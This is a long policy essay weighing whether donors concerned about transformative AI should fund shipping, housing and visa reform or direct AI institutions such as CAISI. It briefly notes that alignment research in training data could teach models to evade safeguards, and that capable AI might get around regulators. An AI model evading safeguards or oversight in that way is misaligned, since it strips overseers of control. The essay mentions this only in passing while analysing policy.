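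Balsa's work on the Jones Act had moved more slowly. Two years after Balsa announced the project, the two economic studies it had funded were unfinished, and so was the binder of evidence and summaries for policymakers.

### Good outcomes that go together

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, makes a broader version of the argument. *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026), by its new head of public policy, Caleb Watney, describes a team that will strengthen the institutions that have to deal with powerful AI. Watney also oversees the organisation's fund for abundance and growth, and thinks the two jobs belong together because "good outcomes are correlated". He argues that where officials respond quickly to new biological and cyber threats, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is also more likely to speed up trials of AI-designed drugs, because both depend on things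 such as technical talent, legal authority and people with good judgement.

Watney doubts that anyone can write the right AI rules in advance. Two or three years ago, he says, AI safety researchers agreed that models should train on alignment research so that they would understand what people want from them. The emerging view is that they should not, because the same material can teach a model how to evade safeguards. A law requiring the old practice would now do harm. He would rather fund institutions that can notice such a change and act on it.

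For the donor to choose general reform over direct preparation, she needs to believe that:

- capacity built in one field carries over to AI;
- it arrives before the main decisions about AI;
- officials use it well;
- the next dollar does more here than in direct work.

Doubts about these claims compound. Someone who gives even odds to each of carry-over, timing and good use can expect only one-eighth of the hoped-for effect, before comparing costs.

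### Whether competence carries over

Good outcomes can be correlated without causing each other. Suppose that half of all possible futures have good political leadership. With good leaders, drug-approval reform and wise decisions about AI each have a 60% chance of happening. With bad leaders, each has a 20% chance. If neither outcome affects the other, AI decisions go well in 50% of the futures with drug-approval reform and in only 33% of those without it. Yet a donor who paid for the reform would not have improved AI policy, because in this example only better leadership would make both outcomes more likely.

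Watney does offer some causal routes. A congressional staffer who worked with him on H-1B visas might be the person he needs a year later for a win on science policy. Someone who has learned how infrastructure permits work can see what is delaying data centres. These examples are believable, though people remember the contacts that proved useful better than those that didn't. The examples also mostly concern the skills of advocates rather than the competence of the state. A shipping campaign may teach a few people how to get a bill through Congress, and some of them may later work on AI. A donor who wants this could instead pay them to learn by working on an AI bill.

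There is little evidence that state capacity spreads from one field to another, and some evidence suggests that it doesn't. In early 2020, the US government distributed faulty coronavirus tests. By December it had authorised vaccines that it had helped to develop and manufacture in record time. The same president and Congress were in office throughout, so the difference had more to do with the particular agencies and their powers, money and staff. *AI & Policy 1/3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on decades of governance reform in developing countries and argues that such reforms can work but have to be tailored to each place. This suggests that a donor can't improve the future AI regulator by fixing the shipping regulator.

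The transfer of knowledge between neighbouring fields is more plausible. Balsa could object to the export rule at short notice because it already knew which ships existed.

General reform can also help AI policy when a rule in another field blocks something that AI policy needs. Watney says that uncertainty about antitrust law could stop AI companies from coordinating on safety. Many of the best researchers at those companies were born abroad, and they can't take part in classified discussions with officials because the government has no quick way to vet them. The donor can check how reforming security clearances would lead to a decision about AI because there are few steps between them, even though the reform is outside AI law.

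Some reforms could also do more good after transformative AI than before it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulators in the US or Europe. Like Dean Ball, he expects a backlog of AI-designed drugs at this stage. He wants agencies to set standards now for accepting AI predictions of toxicity, for example, so that companies can drop unnecessary tests as soon as the predictions are reliable. Amodei sells AI and would profit from faster approvals, but his reasoning seems right. Such a reform would have a retained share above 1, even if it had no effect on decisions about AI. In the earlier example with a 10% arrival rate, raising the retained share from 0 to 1.5 increases the value of the slow action from 3.7 units to 17.5, compared with 5 for the fast one.

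Watney asks what becomes scarce when intelligence gets cheaper, and his list includes energy, transmission lines, housing and permits. A donor looking for reforms with a high retained share could start with that list. However, very capable AI might get around a slow regulator without anyone's help, which would lower the share.

### Short windows for reform

Governments usually reform themselves slowly. *AI & Policy 1/3* describes years of adopting a system, making mistakes and adjusting. Amodei complains that in the several years Congress may need to pass a law, AI can go from a toy to outperforming experts. A donor who starts improving the civil service in 2027 may get results only after the decisions she hoped to influence have been made.

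Watney replies that policy often changes in bursts. Sputnik led the US to create NASA, the research agency DARPA and a large education programme within a year. The September 11 attacks led to the PATRIOT Act and the Department of Homeland Security. At such times, legislators use whatever ideas and people are at hand, so he wants vetted proposals and trusted experts in place beforehand. Preparing a bill also takes much less time than reforming an agency.

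The value of that preparation depends on how often windows open. If windows open at a constant yearly rate w and transformative AI arrives at a constant yearly rate h, the chance that a window opens first is w/(w + h). If h is 10%, that chance is two in three for a field that gets a window every five years on average, and one in nine for a field that gets one every eighty years.

Coastal shipping looked like the second kind of field until March 2026, when the Trump administration suspended the Jones Act for certain cargoes for 60 days because war with Iran had disrupted energy supplies. In April it extended the waiver by 90 days, making it by far the longest and broadest since the Second World War, according to The Maritime Executive's *White House Extends Jones Act Waiver, Drawing Outrage From Industry* (2026). In November it extended the waiver a third time, to 14 February 2027, according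 to Holland & Knight's *DHS Extends Jones Act Waiver For A 3rd Time* (2026). The White House estimates that the waiver has let another 90 million barrels of petroleum move between US ports, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 338 voyages by foreign ships, according to PortNews' *Trump extends US Jones Act waiver for foreign ships*.

Balsa had been preparing for this kind of opportunity, and it came when the binder was, at best, only just finished. The opportunity was also narrower than repeal. The president used a power already in the statute to waive the law for national defence, so he didn't need Congress or a new idea.

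The Jones Act waiver met strong opposition from shipbuilders, shipping companies, unions and senior members of Congress, and in August the administration began to require approval for each voyage, as The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Extends Jones Act Waiver for Another 90 Days* describes. It also cut the list of eligible products from more than 600 customs codes to 237. Mowshowitz had told 80,000 Hours that only thousands of people profit from the law and that reformers could pay them off. Nobody offered them compensation this time, so his plan remains untested, but the people who profit have more allies than he seemed to expect.

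The waiver also complicates the argument from hope. The Maritime Executive reports that many economic analysts think the waiver hardly changed consumer prices and that most of the gain went to refiners and traders. The waiver covers a limited range of goods, so we can't infer from it what full repeal would do. But economists can now study the voyages made under it, which hadn't happened when Balsa commissioned its studies.

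If presidents first use the powers they already have, giving officials flexible powers over AI before a crisis may matter more than having a good bill ready. There may not be much time for either. Amodei thinks the evidence of danger became undeniable in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how serious a threat AI could pose to cybersecurity. He finds policymakers more willing to act but worries that their first steps are at least a year behind the technology. If the window for AI policy is already opening, a programme to improve government in general will probably come too late to use it.

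### A stronger government might do harm

A more capable government is better at whatever it decides to do, including racing to build dangerous AI or surveilling its own citizens. *AI & Policy 1/3* gives the example of a state that uses better access to science to build more dangerous weapons. It also warns that sound decision-making might serve one country at the expense of others, or help a leader take total control.

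Amodei describes how that last danger could arise. A fully automated army of drones might obey an unlawful order that human soldiers would refuse, and an AI could work out intimate details of every citizen's life from data already available. Current laws weren't written with either in mind. If such a government made its power permanent, the donor who had made it more competent would have done great harm.

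Watney wants institutions to be wise as well as capable, and proposes, among other things, giving Congress more staff and expertise to oversee the executive's use of AI. *AI & Policy 1/3* favors stronger checks and better incentives over giving leaders more strategic capability. This is good advice, but capability is easier for a donor to fund, because she can pay for engineers or faster procurement and count the results. Nobody has a dependable way to make a department wise, so funding auditors, inspectors and congressional staff is probably the best substitute.

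General reform could also bring AI sooner by making the country richer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risk of AI killing everyone, asked in 2013 whether slower economic growth would leave more time for safety work. He worried that growth would speed up AI development more than safety research, because development can make better use of more people and computers working in parallel, while safety research depends on insights that have to come one after another. He wasn't proposing to slow the economy deliberately.

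Richer societies have lived better and coped better with their problems, and the usual defence of growth is that this will probably continue. That is a good reason to expect growth to help people before the transition, but it doesn't show that the transition itself would go better. If growth brought AI, safety research and competent regulation all forward by a year, people would face the same transition a year earlier. Growth improves the outcome only if it helps the protective work more than the dangerous work, perhaps by making countries less desperate or less hostile to each other, and worsens it only if it does the reverse. Elections and the training of experts don't speed up much when the economy does, which gives Yudkowsky's side some support.

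The dispute hardly matters for most reforms, because they would have so little effect on the speed of AI development. Suppose repealing the Jones Act made the US economy permanently larger by $100 billion a year, about a third of 1%, and AI spending rose in proportion. If AI spending is growing by 50% a year, it would reach any given level about three days sooner.

Permitting reform could speed up AI development directly, for example by removing the years a data centre may wait for a power line. Mowshowitz wants to replace NEPA partly because it holds up green energy projects, but data centres could use the same power. Faster permits might also move data centres to the US from elsewhere without changing how many the world builds, and whether that is good depends on whom the donor trusts to build AI. When she considers permitting reform, she therefore has to decide what she thinks of faster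 AI development, which she can ignore when she considers shipping reform.

### Capacity aimed at AI

A donor who likes the argument for better institutions can also fund the ones that will handle AI. Watney points to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. He estimates that CAISI would need about $84 million a year to carry out its part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He blames the lack of funding on inertia and a lack of political interest, and thinks advocates can overcome both.

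Suppose, with invented numbers, that CAISI is underfunded by $60 million a year, and that $2 million of advocacy raises the chance of closing the gap for five years by 5 percentage points. The donor's $2 million would produce an expected $15 million of public spending on testing AI, all in an office whose findings could affect the decisions she cares about. An effort to improve the whole federal government would have to change a great many offices to reach the few relevant to those decisions.

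Watney sees essentially no downside to a well-run CAISI, but *AI & Policy 1/3* suggests that officials who learn how powerful AI is may pay more attention to its power than to the risk of losing control of it, and start an arms race. By late 2026, though, AI companies have told governments a good deal about its power, so a competent tester seems more likely to correct officials' understanding than to alarm them.

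Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* sets out a wider programme. They think that transformative AI may arrive in the next ten years or so, that nobody knows how best to govern it, and that the institutions needed to govern it take a long time to build. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. Companies would report on their most advanced models, and employees could report dangers to the right government office without fear of retaliation. Governments would test models before release and set standards for protecting them from theft. Regulators could update legal definitions without waiting for a new statute. Winter and Bullock expect the programme to cost taxpayers money but place almost no burden on companies.

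Winter and Bullock argue that optimists and pessimists about AI should both support building government capacity, since they disagree only about what to do with it later. Someone who mainly fears government misuse of AI might not agree, because new powers and better information would help a misbehaving government too. Winter and Bullock also say that governments can justify almost any measure that even slightly improves the odds of a good transition. That may be true of a government with trillions to spend, but it doesn't help a donor choose among measures.

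Amodei supported this kind of preparation and now thinks it isn't enough. He wants mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the others worse. The government could block a model that failed. If Congress agrees, the government will almost immediately need the staff and expertise that Winter and Bullock want to build, either to run the tests or to inspect the private firms that do.

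The best case for funding general reform over direct AI policy is that AI policy already has enough money. In 2023, Mowshowitz thought Balsa would be wrong to enter AI advocacy because so many groups were already doing it. But he thought it much better to fund and guide those groups than to start another, so his view is not a reason to avoid donating to them. Watney now expects a shortage of good people to limit the field more than a shortage of money, and Anthropic promises substantial funding for its own proposals. Both make an extra dollar for AI policy less valuable, though money spent training or hiring capable people would still help with the shortage. Balsa, by contrast, says that each new study costs about $30,000 and that it could run through 2026 on another $50,000.

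### Suspicious convergence

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes on effective altruism, coined the phrase "suspicious convergence" for the claim that the best policy for one goal is also the best for another. Suppose a donor scores 1,000 policy projects on how much they help the economy and how much they help the AI transition, and that both scores follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, which is a generous assumption. The best project for the economy would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average on the economic score, but its expected AI score would be only about 1.6 above average. Roughly 50 of the other projects would have a higher AI score than that. So even if Watney is right that good outcomes go together, the best reform for growth is unlikely to be the best one for AI.

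The objection applies to Mowshowitz, who found the Jones Act while looking for easy policy wins but told 80,000 Hours that his core reason for the work is its link to AI. He can answer that he never called this work the best way to help with AI, and that he works mainly on AI anyway. He also thinks the reforms are worth having for their ordinary benefits, which the objection doesn't affect. *AI & Policy 1/3* raises a related worry about its own argument that regulation and institutional decision-making matter most for transformative AI. These are the areas its author understands best, and he suspects motivated reasoning.

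The donor can check for it by first listing the decisions about AI that she most wants to improve, then asking who will make them and what those people lack. This might lead her to CAISI, congressional staff or security clearances, but is very unlikely to lead her to coastal shipping.

This check leaves out one advantage of general reform, which is that it still helps if people have misjudged the danger they are preparing for. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who has worked in grantmaking, distinguishes broad attempts to improve the long-run future, such as work on better education or government, from targeted ones that prepare for a particular danger. Someone in 1900 who wanted to protect the people of 2000 could not have worked on nuclear safety, but could have done some good by making governments more honest and less warlike.

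A donor who expects transformative AI within ten years knows much more about the problem than that person did, and has less time for broad improvements to build on each other. *AI & Policy 1/3* also leans towards specific policies, noting that most campaign groups concentrate on their own issue rather than on how governments make decisions. Its main reservation was that good specific policies were hard to identify at the time. Watney, Amodei, and Winter and Bullock have since named several.

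She still doesn't know which danger from AI will come first or what the right response will be. But testers who understand the models and legislators' aides who can explain the results would be useful in most of the cases she can imagine, so she can fund their work as AI preparation. She would have to justify shipping or permitting reform by its ordinary benefits and its retained share.

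## Housing reform

The donor has more reason to fund work on housing than on shipping. High rents take a large part of many families' income, and people will probably still want well-located homes after transformative AI arrives. She needs to know how much reform lowers rents, how soon, and how much of the benefit would last after AI arrives.

### How rules limit building

Where zoning allows only one house on a plot, the owner can't build six flats there, even if many people want to rent them. Planners call relaxing these limits "upzoning". A developer also needs a permit for each building, and getting one can take years even where the zoning allows the project.

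*How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?* (Soltas and Gruber, 2026) describes the permitting process in Los Angeles. A project with 50 or more homes, or one that asks for a zoning exception, goes through a planning review in which officials can use their own judgement. Opponents can appeal to a commission of political appointees, which holds public hearings. The plans then go through a technical check. About three in four developments with five or more homes also face some form of state environmental review.

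The cost of permitting is hard to observe because permits aren't sold separately. But a landowner in Los Angeles County can get a project approved and then sell the plot with its permits. Soltas and Gruber used property listings from 1995 to 2024 to track plots advertised more than once, and compared price changes on plots that gained permits with those on plots that didn't. Approval raised the price of vacant land by 50%, or $48 per square foot of land. Developers would be unlikely to pay that much more unless skipping the permitting process was worth about as much to them. Permitting accounts for roughly a third of the gap between what homes in Los Angeles sell for and what they cost to build, and zoning presumably accounts for much of the rest.

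A standard 30-home block takes 4.2 years from permit application to completion in Los Angeles County, about twice as long as in Raleigh or Fort Worth. Four years after being sold, about 35% of plots without permits held a finished building, and the share was 8 to 12 percentage points higher for similar plots with permits. This evidence is weaker than the price comparison because it compares different plots, which may differ in ways the data don't show. Buyers may also pay part of the 50% premium for land with permits because they are reassured that it has no hidden problem, such as lead in the soil. Soltas and Gruber estimate that this could explain up to 40% of the premium.

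Los Angeles isn't typical either. The median permitting time for large blocks that need discretionary approval is 7.5 months in Boston, 13 in Los Angeles and 33 in San Francisco, according to Council of Economic Advisers figures on a Claremont McKenna College page.

### Auckland's rezoning

Most upzonings have covered a few streets or a single district, and studies of them often find little extra building. Auckland, New Zealand's largest city, allowed denser housing on about three-quarters of its residential land in November 2016. Annual permits for new homes rose from about 9,200 in 2015 to 21,000 in 2022.

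Some of that rise might have happened without the reform. To estimate how much, Greenaway-McGrevy (2025), in *Can zoning reform increase housing construction?*, built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other New Zealand areas chosen to match Auckland before the reform. In 2021 Auckland issued 12.2 permits per thousand residents, compared with 5.9 in the synthetic control. Over seven years the difference came to 52,200 of Auckland's 112,300 permits. He then repeated the comparison for 50 other places, pretending that each had carried out the reform, and none diverged from its synthetic control as sharply as Auckland did.

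In *Can Zoning Reform Reduce Housing Costs?*, Greenaway-McGrevy and So (2024) applied the same method to rents. They estimated that six years after the reform, rents would have been about 28% higher without it, which means the reform lowered them by about 22%.

The economists Cameron Murray and Tim Helm dispute that the reform had a measurable effect. In *The Auckland myth*, published by Fresh Economic Thinking, they criticise a study by Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips that compared upzoned areas of Auckland with other areas of the city and found about 22,000 extra permits in five years. That study left out permits from an earlier housing programme and assumed that building would have followed a straight-line trend without the reform. When Murray and Helm replaced the line with a curve, the estimate fell to about 4,500. They also point out that Wellington had a similar boom without upzoning.

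Donovan and Maltman (2024), in *Dispelling myths*, reply that many of the omitted permits were for areas that Auckland never upzoned, and that the result survives when they are included. The earlier programme is also a poor guide to what would have happened without reform, because from 2013 it let some developers build under a draft of the new rules. Wellington is a doubtful comparison too, because Lower Hutt, a city in the same urban area, upzoned on its own in the late 2010s. Maltman and Greenaway-McGrevy (2024), in *Going it Alone*, find that this nearly tripled housing starts in Lower Hutt but raised them by only 10 to 18% across the wider region, so it can't explain all of Wellington's boom. Maltman has therefore worked with Greenaway-McGrevy, whose research he defends in *Dispelling myths*. The synthetic control doesn't depend on the straight line, and the best reading is that the reform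 caused a lot of building.

The estimate for rents is much shakier. Donovan and Maltman cite an earlier version of the permit study that found 43,500 extra permits after six years. Murray and Helm calculate that 100 recent permits have added about 69 homes, after subtracting demolitions and abandoned projects. At that rate, the extra permits added about 30,000 homes, or less than 6% of the 530,000 that Auckland had in 2016. In most studies, 1% more homes lowers prices or rents by less than 1%. *Inequality, not regulation, drives America's housing affordability crisis* (Buchholz, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates from 0.19% in Germany to 0.89% at the top of a long-run projection for Auckland. By these estimates, 6% more homes should have lowered Auckland's rents by 1 to 5%, which leaves most of the 22% unexplained.

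MacroBusiness' *Housing supply YIMBY's are frauds* (2025) offers one explanation, that many people left Auckland during the pandemic. A simpler comparison also gives a smaller effect. Blick reports that rents rose 22% in Auckland between 2017 and 2024 and 34% in New Zealand as a whole, so Auckland's rents ended up about 9% lower than if they had followed the national trend. The donor might expect a reform on this scale, which few American cities have attempted, to lower rents by 3% to 10% within six or seven years.

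### Inequality or regulation

Buchholz and colleagues go further and doubt that deregulation can make expensive American cities affordable at all. They find that average rent and average income in the San Francisco area both rose by about 600% between 1980 and 2019, while the wages of workers without a degree rose by only 255%. In lightly regulated Houston, average rent rose by 326% and average income by 389%. They argue that housing markets work normally and rents follow average income, so people whose pay lags behind the average can't keep up. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025) likewise conclude that relaxing the rules may not make housing much more affordable.

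But rents would also follow incomes if strict zoning kept builders from responding to demand. Where builders can respond freely, rents should depend more on the cost of building, and in Houston rents rose more slowly than incomes. High rents can also raise a city's average income by driving poorer people away. In *Inequality matters in housing—but supply still sets the price*, Tuohey (2026) accepts that inequality matters but argues that local rules decide whether demand produces homes or only higher prices.

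Buchholz and colleagues also simulate a building boom in which the number of homes grows by 1.5% a year. In San Francisco, a typical worker with no college education would be able to rent the median one-bedroom flat for 30% of their wage after 18 years on very favourable assumptions and 124 years on unfavourable ones. Resnikoff (2026), in *There Is No Housing Affordability Without Building More Housing*, objects that this is an extraordinarily high standard of affordability, since many such workers share a flat or rent a cheaper one.

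For the donor, every fall in rent counts, whether or not a city crosses a threshold. The number of homes in the San Francisco area grew by about 0.7% a year between 2000 and 2020, so the simulated boom adds 0.8 percentage points a year to that rate. If each 1% of extra homes lowers rents by 0.5%, rents after ten years would be about 4% lower than otherwise. This would save a tenant with a monthly rent of $2,050 about $80 a month, a useful amount but far too little to end a housing crisis.

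A donor shouldn't count all of the rent savings as a gain to society, because most of what existing tenants save comes from their landlords. Take a city with 100,000 rented homes at $24,000 a year, where reform adds 5,000 homes and lowers rents by 4%. Tenants in the old homes save $96 million a year, and their landlords lose the same amount. If a new home costs $16,000 a year to provide, the net gain is about $38 million a year, because people value the new homes at more than they cost. A donor who thinks a dollar matters more to a tenant than to a landlord can add something for the transfer, but she should say how much.

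### The missing trillions

Campaigners often claim a much larger benefit as well. If software engineers or nurses would produce more in San Francisco than elsewhere but can't find homes there, the whole country is poorer. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti (2019) modelled American workers choosing among cities based on wages and rents, and estimated that limits on housing in highly productive cities lowered US growth by 36% between 1964 and 2009.

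The economist Brian Greaney later reported errors in the calculation and found a far smaller effect after correcting them. Buchholz and colleagues separately object that local industries and labour markets adjust too easily in the model. San Francisco has lost much of its clerical and production work, and cheap flats alone wouldn't bring back the employers who provided it.

The mechanism is still sensible, and Soltas and Gruber cite the 2019 paper among the evidence that scarce housing lowers national output. But the 36% figure is unreliable, so the donor shouldn't use it for b(t), the yearly benefit in her formula. It would make almost any zoning campaign look like an excellent buy at any plausible timeline.

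### Waiting for the homes

Auckland's council published its plan for denser growth in May 2012. The new rules took full effect four and a half years later, and permits per resident doubled almost five years after that. A donor who starts a campaign in late 2026 could easily wait until the mid-2030s for most of the new homes.

Suppose, optimistically, that only half of a housing reform's benefit comes after year 6. The chance that transformative AI has not arrived by then is 84% if its arrival rate is 3% a year, 55% at 10% and 30% at 20%. The later a benefit comes after year 6, the more likely transformative AI is to arrive first.

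Real reforms take longer to produce most of their benefit, because homes last for decades. Suppose the first extra homes open in year 4, and the benefit grows steadily until year 12, then stays level until year 40. The table shows how much of the reform's value remains at each arrival rate, compared with a world without transformative AI. It uses the same 3% discount rate as before and three values of the retained share.

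| Arrival rate | Chance AI has not arrived by year 6 | Value left, retained share 0 | Retained share 0.25 | Retained share 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 84% | 55% | 66% | 77% |
| 10% a year | 55% | 17% | 38% | 59% |
| 20% a year | 30% | 5% | 29% | 52% |

If none of the benefits of housing reform would last after transformative AI arrives, short timelines leave almost no case for it. A donor who funds it while expecting transformative AI within a few years must believe either that the reform is extraordinarily cheap or that a good part of its benefit will last.

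Short timelines also change which reforms are best. Opening a long-lasting home two years sooner raises its value by about 6% if the only discount is 3% a year. Adding a 10% annual chance that transformative AI arrives, with none of the home's value retained afterward, increases the gain to about 30%. Faster permits for buildings that zoning already allows therefore become more valuable relative to rezoning, whose benefits come later. Soltas and Gruber find that approval takes about two years of a Los Angeles project that lasts five years from the purchase of the land, so faster permits could shorten such projects.

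### Land when labour is cheap

The retained share depends on whether well-located homes would still be scarce. AI might make nearly everything except land cheap to produce, and economists have drawn opposite conclusions from this possibility.

One argument is that land will become more valuable relative to everything else. In a 2017 paper on AI and inequality, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that landowners may collect much of the gain from automation because the supply of land, unlike that of machines, is fixed. How much they collect depends on how readily people accept other goods in place of land, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 1, a 1% rise in the relative price of land leads people to use 1% less land relative to other goods.

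Suppose output grows tenfold while a city's land area stays fixed, and people initially spend 5% of their income on land. With an elasticity of 1, land becomes ten times as expensive relative to other goods and still takes 5% of spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, it becomes a hundred times as expensive and takes about a third. With an elasticity of 2, it becomes about three times as expensive and takes less than 2%. Buchholz and colleagues found a close match between rents and average incomes, which best fits an elasticity near 1, though four decades of ordinary growth are weak evidence about a tenfold jump.

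Zoning could decide who gains from cheaper construction even if land's share of spending never rises. Suppose robots halve the $400,000 cost of building a home that sells for $800,000. If zoning fixes the number of homes, buyers still bid $800,000 and the landowner keeps the extra $200,000. If anyone may build, competition among builders passes much of the saving on to buyers. This is the strongest step in the argument because it requires only cheap construction and a binding limit on the number of homes. A land value tax could collect the same $200,000 for the public without discouraging building, since owners can't reduce the supply of land. It would also capture the windfall that landowners get from upzoning.

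The pattern in Buchholz and colleagues' data could become harsher after the transition. If profits from AI raised average income while wages fell, rents could rise with the average and leave people who own neither land nor shares worse off. Building more homes would help them a little, but much less than giving them a share of the profits.

The opposite argument is that if AI leaves nobody with an office to go to, people will stop paying extra to live near one. A worker who saves an hour a day by living near the office, and values that hour at $25, will pay about $6,000 a year more for the location. But people also live in cities for friends, schools and restaurants, and not having to go to an office can raise demand for housing. In separate research, John Mondragon and Johannes Wieland estimated that remote work explained more than half of the rise in US house prices from late 2019 to late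 2021, because people at home all day wanted more room. People without jobs might want more room too, but how much they could pay would depend on how the gains from AI were shared.

Cheap transport and construction might also open up new land. Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger (2017) studied house prices in 14 rich countries since 1870. Prices changed little until the middle of the twentieth century and then rose steeply, and higher land prices explain about 80% of that rise. They suggest that railways and cars had earlier kept land cheap by making more of it reachable. Self-driving cars and construction robots could do so again, but a new town today needs planning permission, water and roads, so opening up cheap land may still require housing reform.

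A donor could estimate how much of the reform's value would remain. Suppose she assigns a 15% probability to a catastrophe in which the reform helps nobody, and 50% to a world where location matters so little that the reform does a tenth of its former good. She assigns 25% to a world where location matters as much as now but governments would soon relax zoning anyway, so the reform keeps 40% of its value. In the remaining 10%, land is scarce and the old rules would have stayed without the reform, so it keeps all its value. Her retained share is then 0.25. At an arrival rate of 10%, the reform keeps 38% of its value, and more than half of that comes after the transition, the period for which she has the least evidence.

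She should use a lower number for reforms that only speed up paperwork, because AI could soon prepare and check building plans in minutes. AI is less likely to shorten a public hearing where neighbours object.

### Effects on the transition itself

Housing reform would slightly reduce living costs for people who lose their jobs to AI, which is one reason some people value it as preparation. The $80 a month in lower rent from the San Francisco example comes to $960 a year, or about 2.5% of the roughly $39,000 that the typical worker there with no college education earned in Buchholz and colleagues' data. Unemployment insurance would replace far more of a lost wage. Homeowners who lost their jobs might be worse off under the reform, because their houses would be worth less when they needed to sell or borrow against them.

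A second hope, which Mowshowitz shares, is that people with affordable homes will be less angry and think more clearly about AI. Nobody seems to have tested this, and voters would find it hard to notice a fall in rents of a few per cent while incomes and jobs were changing quickly. A donor who presented zoning reform as AI policy could also lose votes for the reform, by making an accusation against the "abundance" movement more believable. The movement wants to remove barriers to building homes and infrastructure, and The Argument's *Stop calling housing regulations “small-bore”* describes critics who now accuse it of being a front for data centres. The magazine replies that data centre developers have little trouble building without such help, and that the bills the main abundance groups are working on have nothing to do with data centres.

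Cheaper housing in San Francisco would also help both AI companies and safety groups hire. At $960 per person, a safety group with 50 staff would save less than $50,000 a year, even if it cut salaries by the full amount. AI companies already pay enough for their staff to compete for flats. The effect is tiny for both, and nobody has shown which side it would help more. None of these three routes gives the donor a good reason to include an effect on the AI transition when valuing housing reform. Neither do the broader hopes that one reform improves government everywhere or that growth makes the transition go better.

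### The Abundance and Growth Fund

In March 2025, Coefficient Giving launched its Abundance and Growth Fund, promising at least $120 million over three years for housing, science and other growth policies (Berger and Reid, 2025, *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*). Half came from Good Ventures, a foundation, and the rest from other private donors, including Patrick Collison, who helped start the "progress studies" movement. Coefficient Giving had already given almost $27 million to housing reform since 2015.

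Berger and Reid justify the fund by arguing that scientific progress drives growth, that restrictive rules raise rents and keep people from moving to productive cities, and that both American parties have become more interested in removing such rules. They chose a three-year commitment partly because political support can change quickly. They do not list AI among their reasons, and neither does Coefficient Giving's current page about the fund.

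The AI-related reasons for housing reform come from Watney, who now oversees the fund. He claims that good outcomes are correlated, which would be a transition effect, and this claim has the weaknesses already described. He also argues that housing is among the things likely to stay scarce when intelligence gets cheaper. This argument concerns the retained share and fits housing much better.

Open New York, a grantee of the fund, helped to win "City of Yes", the fund's best-known housing success and the largest change to New York City's zoning since 1961. The city's planners expect it to produce 80,000 extra homes over 15 years. If builders finished the same number each year, a similar reform starting today would produce about 64,000 of those homes before transformative AI at an arrival rate of 3% a year, 41,000 at 10% and 25,000 at 20%. Even 25,000 is a lot of homes, though New York needs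 hundreds of thousands more.

That also doesn't account for how many of the homes a grant caused. Open New York was one of many groups behind the reform, and planners' forecasts can be wrong. The fund nearly triples what Coefficient Giving had committed to housing and innovation policy, so the strongest housing groups may already have all the money they can use well. A smaller donor would probably do more good by funding a local campaign that the fund has passed over, especially one that could get homes approved within a year or two.

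## Visas for skilled workers and AI researchers

Immigration reform can take effect sooner than housing reform. An engineer can start work within months of a new visa's introduction, but a new zoning law may take a decade to produce the housing she needs. The donor's AI timelines are therefore a weaker argument against immigration reform than against housing reform. However, some of the immigrants would build AI. To judge whether that helps the transition, the donor needs a view on faster AI progress and on rivalry with China.

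### Where America's AI researchers come from

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, sampled 675 researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of those working at US institutions, 31% earned their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in India and Europe. First degrees are only a rough guide to where people grew up, but these figures suggest that more than half of America's top AI researchers came from abroad. By 2022, graduates of Chinese universities made up 38% of top AI researchers in the United States, according to a Paulson Institute study cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

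Many AI graduate students and company founders in the United States also come from abroad. In *AI and Immigrants* (2023), the National Foundation for American Policy found that foreign students made up 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields, and that 28 of 43 leading American AI companies had an immigrant founder. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were immigrants, and that seven were born in China.

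Most of those who come seem to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and then worked in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. One who returned to China, in 2023, was Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

A Hoover Institution study (2026) seems to find the opposite. Among the 356 researchers credited on the main papers from DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China. But this sample is a poor guide to how many leave, because people who write papers for a Chinese company will include many returnees and few who stayed in the United States. The study's more useful finding is that over half the researchers had never held a position outside China, so China can now staff a leading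 lab largely with people whom American visa policy never affected.

China is also recruiting from abroad. Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?* describes Chinese offers of competitive salaries, research funding and relocation packages. Half the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to Economist figures in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The United States is keeping the people it already has, but it can rely less on new ones coming.

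### The $100,000 fee

The main American visa for skilled workers is the H-1B, which lasts three to six years. Congress allows 65,000 new ones a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from these limits. Employers used to pay $2,000 to $5,000 in fees for each worker.

In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions, mainly those for workers hired from abroad. A court in Washington upheld it that December, according to Jackson Lewis' *$100K H-1B Fee Case Fast-Tracked in Federal Appeals Court*. In June 2026, a judge in Boston ruled that Trump had exceeded his authority, and in July an appeals court declined to suspend that ruling. Trump extended the payment until September 2027 anyway. Twelve days later, a California judge also blocked it because the agencies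 had skipped the required rulemaking procedure, according to The Straits Times' *Second judge blocks Trump's US$100,000 fee for new H-1B worker visas*. Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee* (2026) reports that officials had begun approving some petitions without the payment by late October, though the government has appealed.

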